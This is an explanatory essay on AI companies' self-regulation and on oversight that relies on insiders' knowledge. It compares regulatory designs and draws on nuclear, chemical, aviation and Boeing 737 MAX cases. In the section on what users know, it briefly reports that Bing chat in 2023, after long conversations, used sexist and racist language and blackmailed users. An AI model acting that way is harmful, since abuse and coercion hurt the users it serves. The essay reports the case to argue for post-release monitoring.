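# Self-regulation by AI companies and oversight that draws on inside knowledge

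## What self-regulation is and why overseers need inside knowledge

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces rules for its own conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Much of AI governance takes this form. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, largely decide for themselves which dangers to test for, what safeguards to add and when a model is fit for release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, lists the instruments companies had adopted by the spring of 2025, including their own safety policies, the commitments they gave to the White House in 2023 and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

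Governments have also begun to legislate, but no statute changes the fact that the people who build, run and use an AI system know the most about it. Legislators and inspectors will miss faults if they don't draw on that knowledge, but drawing on it means relying on people with a stake in the conclusions.

### Who writes, who checks, who punishes

Three questions separate the main arrangements: who writes the rules, who checks that the company follows them, and who punishes a breach.

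| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company or its industry | The company or its industry | The company or its industry, with no legal penalty |
| Voluntary commitment | The company, sometimes after talks with a government | The company, plus outsiders as far as they can see in | Nobody under the law; customers, staff or the press may react |
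| Management-based regulation | The state imposes a duty to plan; the company writes the plan | The company first, then inspectors or auditors | The state |
| Government inspection | The state | State inspectors | The state |

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to keep. Management-based regulation legally requires a firm to analyse its own risks and to write and follow a plan, but lets the firm decide what the plan contains. In simple government inspection, officials set the standard and visit or test to see whether the firm meets it. Real regimes mix these approaches. Inspectors often enforce management-based rules, and a company can turn an internal policy into a voluntary commitment by publishing it as a promise.

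Enforced self-regulation, which the Australian scholar John Braithwaite proposed in 1982, is a hybrid. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes a system in which each firm writes its own rules and the state ratifies them, then enforces them if the firm fails to. A chapter in *Regulatory Theory* stresses that government keeps a central role in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement.

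In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain when a state should let firms write their own plans. They divide what a firm does into planning, acting and output. Technology-based rules govern the acting stage, for example by requiring a particular filter, and performance-based rules govern the output, for example by limiting emissions. A performance-based rule works only if the regulator can afford to measure the output, and a technology-based rule works only if firms are similar and their methods are fairly stable. The case for intervening at the planning stage is strongest when neither condition holds.

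The American rules for meat and poultry safety are one example of self-regulation under government oversight. Each plant lists its own hazards, picks the points in its process where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, keeps records and states how it will correct a breach. Officials need enough expertise to tell a serious plan from an empty one, but they don't need to know the plant better than its staff do.

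*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that neither technology rules nor performance rules suit AI as a whole. One model may draft text, write software and give advice in thousands of settings, and the outputs that matter are often too numerous or too hard to define for an outsider to monitor. The title contrasts a guardrail, which protects without further attention, with a leash, which works only while somebody holds it. The plan the paper describes would record a system's current uses and goals, list its possible failures, and commit the firm to a repeated cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. It could also require red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, and give regulators or outside auditors access to this documentation.

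They would keep fixed rules. Regulators can still give a car with AI-assisted brakes an ordinary braking test, and a law could specify how a chatbot must respond to a request for self-harm instructions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines the two approaches by prohibiting some practices outright and calling for a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems.

None of this proves that management-based rules work for AI. Coglianese and Crum base their argument on the nature of the technology and on gains in fields such as food safety. But in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash thought the method's results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make it the main approach to environmental protection.

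### What insiders know

Developers can observe a model before anyone outside the company has tried it. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, on tasks such as writing the company's own code, and think some may never reach the public. The internal version may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the public version. An engineer who reviews the code it writes every day learns things about its behavior under those conditions that a regulator who waits for the release documents does not. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they too lacked much information about how companies use their models internally.

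Operators, the people or organisations that run a system, know how it performs in one place. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical hospital whose AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The radiologist on duty sees which flags are wrong, a senior colleague who audits the diagnoses can spot a pattern in the errors, and a safety officer watches for gradual decline in the tool's performance. These staff also know whether anyone has time to check the tool's output during a busy night shift, which no test of the software alone would reveal.

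Users learn how a system behaves when people use it for their own purposes and for as long as they like. Microsoft's Bing chat feature, which ran on OpenAI technology, gave an early example in February 2023. Coglianese and Crum recount that a conversation of 15 or more questions could easily push it off course, and that it then used sexist and racist language and even blackmailed users. Microsoft described the problem with long sessions in a public review of the product's first week. A tester who stopped after five questions would probably have missed it.

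A regulator that deals with many firms has one advantage over insiders because it can compare the firms. Coglianese and Lazer point out that such an agency often builds up expertise in management problems that the firms share. However, it can base its comparisons only on the information it receives.

### The argument for standing procedures

A standing procedure is a repeated, written process of reporting, review and correction that continues after a system's release. The argument for having one is that no single person holds all the relevant knowledge. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient in real time. A designer follows the system over many cases and retrains it if its performance drifts. A compliance officer can use patients' reports to order retraining. The designer needs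 information from the radiologist and the patient, and will not get it reliably unless someone has the job of passing it on. Gaube and colleagues therefore insist that oversight be deliberate, with named roles and training. They also warn that an organisation can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Their framework is a design proposal, which the hospital example illustrates but does not test.

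Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Coglianese and Crum explain that changes to a model's training set-up can produce wild swings in its behavior, so what staff learned about one model may not hold for the next. Even an unaltered model may do worse as the cases it handles grow different from those it was trained on. A thorough report on last year's model may also describe a system that few people still use. Reviewers therefore have to assess each new version, and reassess it from time to time until the next.

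The present thresholds for frontier models suggest how hard it would be for a legislature to avoid these problems by writing the right rule once. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Ansari (2026) objects in *Beyond Training* that both thresholds ignore capability that a model gains in use, when it generates many answers and selects among them, reasons for longer, or works with software tools. In his illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that spends more computing power on each answer. The second model would fall below both thresholds, so a rule that once captured a capability could miss it when designs change. His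 figures are hypothetical, and he would keep the thresholds as a first screen.

Rules about content can fail in a similar way. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model may still learn to discriminate by using postal codes that correlate with race, and the ban could even stop developers from using the data they need to detect this discrimination.

That leaves the review before release, where much of current practice is concentrated. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes many emerging practices as centred on the model itself, such as better tests, safeguards on inputs and outputs, and limits on access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Such a review can catch common faults, but it is weaker at catching rare ones because they may not appear in a limited number of tests.

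Suppose that a fault appears on average once in 100,000 conversations and that testers run 10,000. The chance that each conversation passes without the fault is 0.99999, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

The test misses the fault more than nine times out of ten. If the public then has 100 million conversations with the model, the fault will occur about 1,000 times.

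| Conversations | Chance of at least one fault | Expected number of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 100 million | practically 100% | 1,000 |

By the same arithmetic, testers who find no fault in 10,000 conversations can rule out only fault rates above roughly one in 3,300, with the usual 95% confidence. A fault that occurs slightly less often than that would still appear about 30,000 times in 100 million conversations.

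These figures assume that the conversations are independent and that the test resembles real use. Skilled testers who look for a particular weakness can do much better than the figures suggest. But short conversations, however many are run, will never reveal a fault that begins at the fifteenth question, so testers who rely on them can do much worse. The severity of a fault also matters, since a thousand sets of self-harm instructions could lead to deaths, while a thousand garbled sentences are a nuisance.

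Even after release, a fault that occurs 1,000 times can go unnoticed, because not every affected user reports it. If one in a hundred complains, ten complaints arrive among all the others, and someone has to notice that they describe the same fault. To help detect such faults, Coglianese and Crum propose user feedback systems and other reporting channels, and point to anonymous reporting in American aviation as a precedent. The AIAAIC repository, a private initiative, already collects AI incidents on a voluntary basis, but Coglianese and Crum favour moving towards mandatory, central reporting, so that firms and regulators could connect an incident with known technical problems.

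### Insiders have interests

The main objection is that the people with the knowledge also have reasons to withhold it. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the expertise that allows a firm to find a hidden hazard also lets it keep that hazard hidden, and they set out the incentives in a small model.

Planning costs the firm an amount C. Carrying out the plan brings a payoff M, which may be negative and which the firm learns only after it has planned. Beforehand it has an expectation, E(M). Left alone, the firm will plan if E(M) − C is above zero and will carry out the plan if M is above zero. Four cases follow:

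- Planning pays and so does carrying out the plan. The firm may regulate itself without compulsion.
- Planning does not look worth its cost, but the plan would pay once made. The state need only compel planning.
- Planning looks worthwhile, but the plan turns out to cost more than it brings in. The state has to compel the firm to carry it out.
- Neither pays. The state has to compel both, and Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

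Voluntary commitments suit only the first case, and even there Coglianese and Lazer caution that some firms will adopt a programme for publicity and neglect its substance.

Requiring firms to act on what they discover can discourage them from looking, as Coglianese and Lazer show with a numerical example. A firm sees a 10% chance that a study of its processes will save it $1 million, so the study is worth doing if it costs less than $100,000. Now the state requires firms to act on whatever they find, and there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a measure that costs the firm $2 million and benefits only the public. The expected payoff drops to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not doing the study. An AI company would face a similar calculation if a bad test result obliged it to delay a product. A duty to act on findings therefore needs to be paired with a duty to search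 and some way for outsiders to see how the search went. Coglianese and Lazer mention penalties for false data, protection for whistleblowers and independent measurement of some of the results.

Auditors can help, and Coglianese and Crum consider some form of audit necessary because firms may otherwise "go through the motions". But an auditor that the firm chooses and pays has a reason to please it. An evaluator whose staff work inside the firm would also depend on it for access.

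Officials can also be subject to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees at the public's expense. This can happen without bribery, since an agency that learns about an industry mainly from the industry may gradually adopt its view of which risks are serious. Coglianese and Lazer add that vague rules give a captured inspector room to interpret them in the firm's favour. Ayres and Braithwaite explain in their article *Tripartism* (1991) that the conditions that let officials and firms cooperate, such as repeated contact and discretion, also let capture develop. The usual remedies are to limit discretion, rotate staff and give each agency several industries to watch, but all of them make it harder for officials to cooperate with firms and gain inside knowledge.

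The notes to *Tripartism* contain a formula for the effect. Let α be the weight that a captured agency gives to the firm's payoff, and 1 − α the weight it gives to its own. When the firm evades a rule, the agency's net gain from punishing it is

α(P_f − T_f) + (1 − α)(P_a − S_a).

Here T_f is the firm's payoff if it evades unpunished and P_f its payoff if the agency punishes it, while S_a is the agency's payoff if it lets the evasion pass and P_a its payoff if it punishes. The first bracket is negative and the second positive. With illustrative payoffs of T_f = 5, P_f = 1, S_a = 0 and P_a = 1, the gain from punishing is 1 − 5α. This is negative when α exceeds 0.2, so an agency that gives the firm's interests more than a fifth of the weight stops enforcing. Sympathy for the firm also makes an agency less inclined to harass a company that is cooperating, and the article concludes that some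 forms of capture are desirable.

Ayres and Braithwaite reply that good design can limit the harmful kind. They propose an enforcement pyramid, a series of increasingly severe sanctions in which the agency uses the most severe least often. The agency begins with persuasion, escalates if the firm evades, and relents when the firm complies. In AI, the steps might be a private query, a formal warning, a fine, and finally an order to withdraw a model. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe the final sanction, the less often the agency will need it, because firms will settle matters at an earlier step. They would also give citizen associations real powers as a third party, so that a firm could not safely rely on winning over only the agency.

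There are good reasons to be cautious about this reply. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, acknowledges that the pyramid needs severe sanctions at its peak and that these are expensive. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that the book's proposals take too little account of the subtle influence of interest groups and are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better. The article on tripartism calls its own case "purely theoretical". The reply also assumes an official with legal power to escalate. A purely voluntary commitment has no such official behind it, so the pyramid has no upper levels, and a company that breaks its commitment risks little beyond its reputation.

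### Four questions for judging a promise

Whether a particular arrangement overcomes these problems is a matter of evidence, which four questions can help to sort.

1. Was the promise precise? An outsider should be able to tell whether the company kept it. Almost any conduct satisfies a promise to "test models before release". A company that promises to run 300,000 test conversations and publish the number of failures can be caught out.

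2. Was it implemented? Implementation means that the company did what it promised. A published policy shows that someone planned. Records, staff accounts and outside checks are better evidence that anyone followed the plan.

3. Did it change conduct? A company may promise what it already did, or what it was about to do for commercial reasons. The proper comparison is with what it would have done without the promise. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers have to approximate it from the company's earlier practice or from similar companies that made no promise.

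4. Did harm fall? Conduct can improve without any reduction in harm, for instance if the new safeguard misses the dangerous cases or if people who misuse one model move to another. Harm can also fall for unrelated reasons: Massachusetts credited its planning law with part of a steep drop in toxic emissions, but Coglianese and Lazer note that many New England states saw better-than-average declines even without comparable programmes. A drop in complaints is weaker evidence still, since a company that makes complaining harder will also receive fewer of them.

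## Nuclear power, chemicals and aviation: self-regulation before AI

Other dangerous industries have relied on inside knowledge for decades, and researchers have checked the results in some of them. American nuclear utilities inspect one another's plants, and chemical manufacturers promised to clean up their own. Pilots report their own mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them, and Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft on the government's behalf. The best measurements come from the chemical industry, and they mostly suggest that voluntary promises work poorly.

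### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and its operators had made a similar mistake, but nobody passed an effective warning to the crew at Three Mile Island. Later that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running reactors and to spread lessons from incidents like the one in Ohio. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of what followed, Rees judges the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another accident at any plant would damage them all.

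The institute sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes institute staff, along with operators, engineers and maintenance supervisors on loan from other utilities. For roughly two weeks they watch shifts in the control room, follow maintenance crews and compare what they see with the institute's written standards. They discuss their findings with the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive, and the institute rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The utility then writes a plan to correct each weakness, which the next team checks. An engineer who runs a similar reactor knows where crews are tempted to cut corners, and can copy anything the host does better.

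The institute shares the ratings with the chief executives but not with the public. Its president goes through the results at the executives' annual meeting, so the head of a badly rated utility sits among peers who know its rating. Those peers also govern the institute. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, describes a board of twelve chief executives and two company presidents, whom the member utilities elect each year.

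Utilities with poor ratings face financial and legal pressure as well as embarrassment. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so poor operation costs a utility money even if nothing goes wrong. The NRC can also shut a plant down. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the institute had twice shown the NRC an assessment it had made of a plant. The NRC then inspected for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

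The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute depended on the NRC's power to close plants. The institute's inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but its owner had not made the changes they wanted. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. A scathing letter from the institute's president, backed by the rest of the industry, helped to force out the utility's senior managers, but only after the closure.

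American reactors ran better after 1979. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and nearly 90% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. But nobody can say how much of this the institute caused, because every utility with a reactor joined it, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, describe the same obstacle in other concentrated industries, where almost all firms tend to adopt a programme at the same time. Any of several other changes could have produced the same improvement. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and in the 1990s utilities began to sell plants to companies that specialised in running them.

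Serious accidents are the outcome that matters most, but they are too rare to show whether the institute works. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* describes this as an inherent difficulty for any regulation that aims to prevent rare catastrophes. Suppose that 100 reactors run for 40 years and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious core damage every year. The chance of no such accident in those 4,000 reactor-years is about 67%. If the institute halved the annual risk, that chance would rise only to about 82%, so 40 years without an accident would be weak evidence that the institute had made reactors safer.

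Rees's account of how managers and crews changed their habits remains the strongest evidence for the institute, but it covers conduct rather than harm. The institute's close relationship with its regulator lets them share information, and could also allow the kind of capture that Ayres and Braithwaite described. The two bodies even report together on the country's nuclear safety, most recently in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

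### Chemicals: a promise without penalties

In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox cite polls in which favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

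Responsible Care has ten guiding principles and originally had six codes with more than 100 management practices. Each firm had to assess accident risks, write emergency plans and work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". The codes did not specify how large the reduction should be, and King and Lenox remark that a firm could satisfy the pollution code with a programme to use less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress every year, the chief executive signed the form, and nobody outside had to check it. A board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

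Dirty firms may join a programme like this to look clean, which economists call adverse selection. Firms may also relax once they have joined, because membership protects their reputation whatever they do, which economists call moral hazard. But some scholars expected that meetings, shared techniques and the embarrassment of lagging behind would improve members' conduct even without penalties. King and Lenox tested which effect was stronger.

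Federal law made the test possible. Since 1987 American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used the reports of 3,606 chemical facilities, which belonged to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year they estimated how much pollution a facility of a given size would usually produce. A facility's relative emissions are the difference between its actual pollution and that estimate:

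relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for its size and branch.

This keeps a large paint factory from looking bad merely because it is large.

The firms that joined were different from the start. They were bigger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, and they polluted more than others in the same line of business. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore mix the effect of the programme with the kind of firm that joined it. King and Lenox dealt with this in two steps. First they estimated

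improvement = (effect of size, visibility, past emissions and so on) + δ × membership + error,

where δ is the difference that remains between members and non-members after the other factors have had their say. It was negative and statistically significant: members improved more slowly. That estimate still goes astray if members differ in some way that the data do not record.

The second step was a fixed-effects model, which gives each firm its own constant to account for lasting differences between firms. Only firms that joined or left during the period then provide information about the effect of membership, and there were few of these, since the number of participating firms rose only from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The difference was no longer significant in this model. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme made members worse, but are more confident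 that it did not make them improve faster than other firms.

Their data also show that the industry cut its toxicity-weighted pollution by nearly half over the decade, with faster progress after 1990. The acceleration came from non-members, while members improved no faster than they had before the programme. King and Lenox mention, as a possible explanation, that Responsible Care drew public attention to the firms outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, though the fixed-effects model should remove that error if it stayed the same over time.

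Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) returned to the question in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant whose owner had not joined. Pollution across their sample was falling by about 4% a year, so joining would have cancelled roughly three and a half years of that decline.

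Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables to deal with the differences between firms that joined and firms that did not. An instrument makes a firm more likely to join but affects pollution at the plant under study only through membership. Their earlier draft gives an example. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, because Dow has already done part of what the programme requires. Dow's plant in Louisiana is then more likely to belong to a member firm, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect the air in Louisiana. By using only the part of membership that such outside circumstances explain, they could set aside a firm's private reasons for joining. They also used the firm's membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and the programme's popularity in the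 firm's branch of the industry.

The method works only if the instruments affect pollution solely through the programme. If Dow's engineers learn a cleaner process in New Jersey and bring it to Louisiana, that assumption fails. Statistical tests can catch some such failures but cannot rule them all out. The size of the increase is also uncertain. In the draft, which covered fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, the average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. Neither version supports the idea that the programme cut pollution by a useful amount.

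The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study, estimated that membership of Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. This estimate again depends on the instruments being sound. They were pollution rules that pushed a firm towards joining but should not affect accidents at a given plant. Matching member plants with similar non-member plants gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100, or about 15% on the same baseline, but matching corrects only for differences that researchers can observe. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents, but no one has established by how much.

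Self-interest may explain why the same programme would help with accidents but not with pollution, although neither study tests this. An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, whereas a routine release costs the firm little. In the terms of Coglianese and Lazer's model, safety planning often pays for itself and pollution planning often does not, so firms do only the first without being forced to.

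Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation, which was one of its purposes. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* measured how much an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms. This spillover grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank once the self-regulatory body existed. Investors or the public may have been right to feel reassured, if accidents had become less likely. But King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect its members by improving how people see a problem without fixing it. A chemical company can benefit from a better reputation while its emissions stay the same.

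### Would outside checks have fixed it?

King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care needed a penalty that "informed outsiders" could impose. The programme later adopted part of this remedy by making third-party certification compulsory from 2005. King has since written, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

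The measured effects of certification are disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared participating plants with others before and after the change, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies also adjusted for the fact that firms chose whether to belong.

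These results weaken the common view that an outside auditor is enough to make a voluntary promise effective. A certifier can confirm that a firm has the required management system even if the firm has not set itself a demanding target. Who pays the certifier also matters. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors' reports became more accurate when the factories no longer chose and paid them. The average effect of certification was near zero, so certification alone was not enough, though some plants may have improved.

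### Chemicals: plans that the law requires

During the 1990s, some American states required factories to study their own use of toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce it, an approach known as management-based regulation. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants in 14 of these states with plants elsewhere, using records from just over 31,000 plants. Plants under a planning law cut their total releases by more than the others did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by changing a process so that it produced less waste.

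Because the law made planning mandatory, it largely removes the problem of self-selection. A plant in one of the 14 states could not opt out if it expected planning to be expensive, and a dirty plant elsewhere could not sign up to improve its image. Bennear could therefore compare plants across states, and before and after a law took effect, rather than relying on which firms chose to plan. But a state that passes a planning law may also have stricter inspectors or more determined environmental groups, which could reduce pollution with or without the plans. Bennear also measured pounds of chemicals, not their toxicity, so a plant could show a large drop by cutting something fairly harmless.

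*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of state pollution-prevention programmes, supports the same conclusion. It covers nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years and estimates an average reduction in releases of 11 to 15%. This gain is worthwhile but modest, which is consistent with what Coglianese and Nash expected from this kind of regulation.

Responsible Care and the state planning laws have similar requirements. Coglianese and Nash classify the trade association's programme as a management-based strategy, alongside a planning rule in the federal Clean Air Act. If plans under state law reduced pollution and plans under a voluntary code did not, compulsion is a more likely explanation than the content of the plans. The comparison is loose, however, because Bennear studied manufacturing in general, the Responsible Care studies covered only chemicals, and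 the researchers measured pollution in different ways.

### Aviation: reports to an agency that cannot punish

Plans and inspections come from managers. Information from pilots and air traffic controllers is harder to collect, because it is often about mistakes they have just made.

In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the chart and the controller's clearance. A United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake about six weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in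 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over them. The FAA still pays for most of the programme.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows.

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, dispatcher or member of the cabin crew describes an incident or a hazard on a form. The top of the form holds the person's name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report. They pass on reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities, and these do not stay confidential.
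3. If something is unclear, an analyst telephones the reporter. This is why the system is confidential and not anonymous: for a short while NASA has to know whom to call.
4. NASA removes the name and other identifying details. It returns the top of the form to the reporter with a date stamp, which is the reporter's proof of having filed, and keeps no copy.
5. When a hazard looks urgent, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. It cannot order them to act.
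6. The cleaned report enters a public database. NASA also uses the reports in research and in a monthly newsletter for aviation workers.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. First, FAA rules forbid the agency to use a report to punish the person who sent it, except in the case of an accident or a crime. Second, if the agency learns of the same violation another way, such as from radar, it can record the violation but will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence. The second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have sent the report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years.

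A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a good reason to report it that evening, because the report's date stamp may save the pilot's licence from suspension if the FAA notices. Reporting does the pilot no harm if the FAA never notices, but it doesn't protect a pilot who broke a rule on purpose. NASA has received around two million reports since 1976, which suggests that people in the industry trust the arrangement.

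The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe flying is. Aviation workers choose what to send, and they have most reason to report the mistakes that could get them punished. A rise in reports about one airport may be due to a new danger there, or to a newsletter article that reminded pilots to write in. There is also no reliable estimate of how many accidents the system has prevented, because it was introduced across the whole country at once, like the nuclear institute, with no comparison group. The case for it rests on particular hazards that were fixed after a report brought them to light.

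### Boeing: employees who certify for the regulator

American aviation also shows a risk of relying on inside knowledge. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it has long authorised some of a manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. Before 2009 the FAA appointed these engineers at Boeing, and they dealt with the agency directly. From 2009, under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA delegated the work to a unit inside Boeing, and the company chose and managed its members. By the late 2010s the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen staff.

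The unit did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. When the sensor failed on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the software repeatedly forced the nose down and the crews could not recover. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in its final report on the 737 MAX (2020), traced part of the failure to the delegated unit. In 2013 Boeing engineers worried that describing the MCAS software as a new function would bring more certification work and training. They decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Some of the employees with this authority also knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken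 more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. They did not tell the FAA.

The committee also obtained an internal survey that Boeing carried out in November 2016, during certification. Of the employees in the unit who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The unit's employees had the relevant knowledge and the legal authority to use it. A survey of perceptions cannot show whether pressure changed any particular decision about MCAS, and a comparable figure for FAA engineers would make it more informative. But Boeing had the results nearly two years before the first crash.

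In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each member of such a unit and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with the members' work. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the same law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings used to decide who is laid off first.

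### Conditions for success and how far AI companies meet them

The cases differ in who stands behind the rules, who does the examining and how much outsiders can see.

| Case | Power behind the rules | Who examines | What outsiders can measure | Who controls the examiner's career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear institute | Federal regulator; insurer | Institute staff and engineers from other utilities | Output and shutdowns, but not ratings | The institute or another utility |
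| Responsible Care before 2005 | Almost none | The member firm | Toxic releases, under federal law | The member firm |
| State planning laws | The state | The plant, under state oversight | Toxic releases, under federal law | The plant's owner |
| Aviation reporting | The FAA | NASA analysts | Individual hazards, but not their frequency | NASA |
| Boeing's delegated unit | The FAA | Boeing employees | Very little before the aircraft flew | Boeing |

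For self-regulation to work, a public authority with real power seems close to necessary. The nuclear institute and the state planning laws had one behind them, while Responsible Care did not and failed to cut pollution. The Boeing case shows that such power is not enough when the regulator sees only what the company's own people pass on. AI companies face such an authority only where a statute covers the conduct in question.

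Peer pressure in the nuclear industry also had unusually favourable conditions. King and Lenox point out that few companies were involved and that regulation limited competition between them. A utility in Ohio lost nothing when a plant in Pennsylvania ran better, so it could lend its engineers and share what it knew. Frontier AI developers are also few, and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. But they compete for the same customers and researchers, and an engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival would learn things worth a great deal of money. A competitor's accident might also bring new business. King and Lenox note, too, that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties that members of an industry can impose on one another. Peer inspection could probably work sooner for security practices or incident handling, where the companies have less to hide from each other, than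 for model design.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation, because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. An AI developer that spends six months on extra safety work pays for all of it, while rivals that did none of the work share the improved reputation.

AI compares worst with the chemical industry on measurement. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care because a law required every large plant, member or not, to report the same chemicals in the same way each year. King and Lenox observe that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no common unit like pounds of arsenic released. Developers choose many of their own tests, and refusal rates on different companies' tests are not comparable. If the leading AI companies had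 made a promise like Responsible Care, with the same disappointing results, outsiders would have struggled to find out.

Aviation reporting might transfer to AI more easily, at least in outline. A body separate from both the company and the regulator would take reports, remove the names and publish the hazards. The incentive to report would need to be different, because pilots report to get a date stamp that protects their licence, and AI engineers have no licence to lose. The main risks to engineers come from their employer, through dismissal, lost shares or a lawsuit, and a regulator's promise of leniency would not protect them from these. A reporting system for AI would have to protect reporters against the company, and removing names, as NASA does, would protect them less when only five people knew about the fault.

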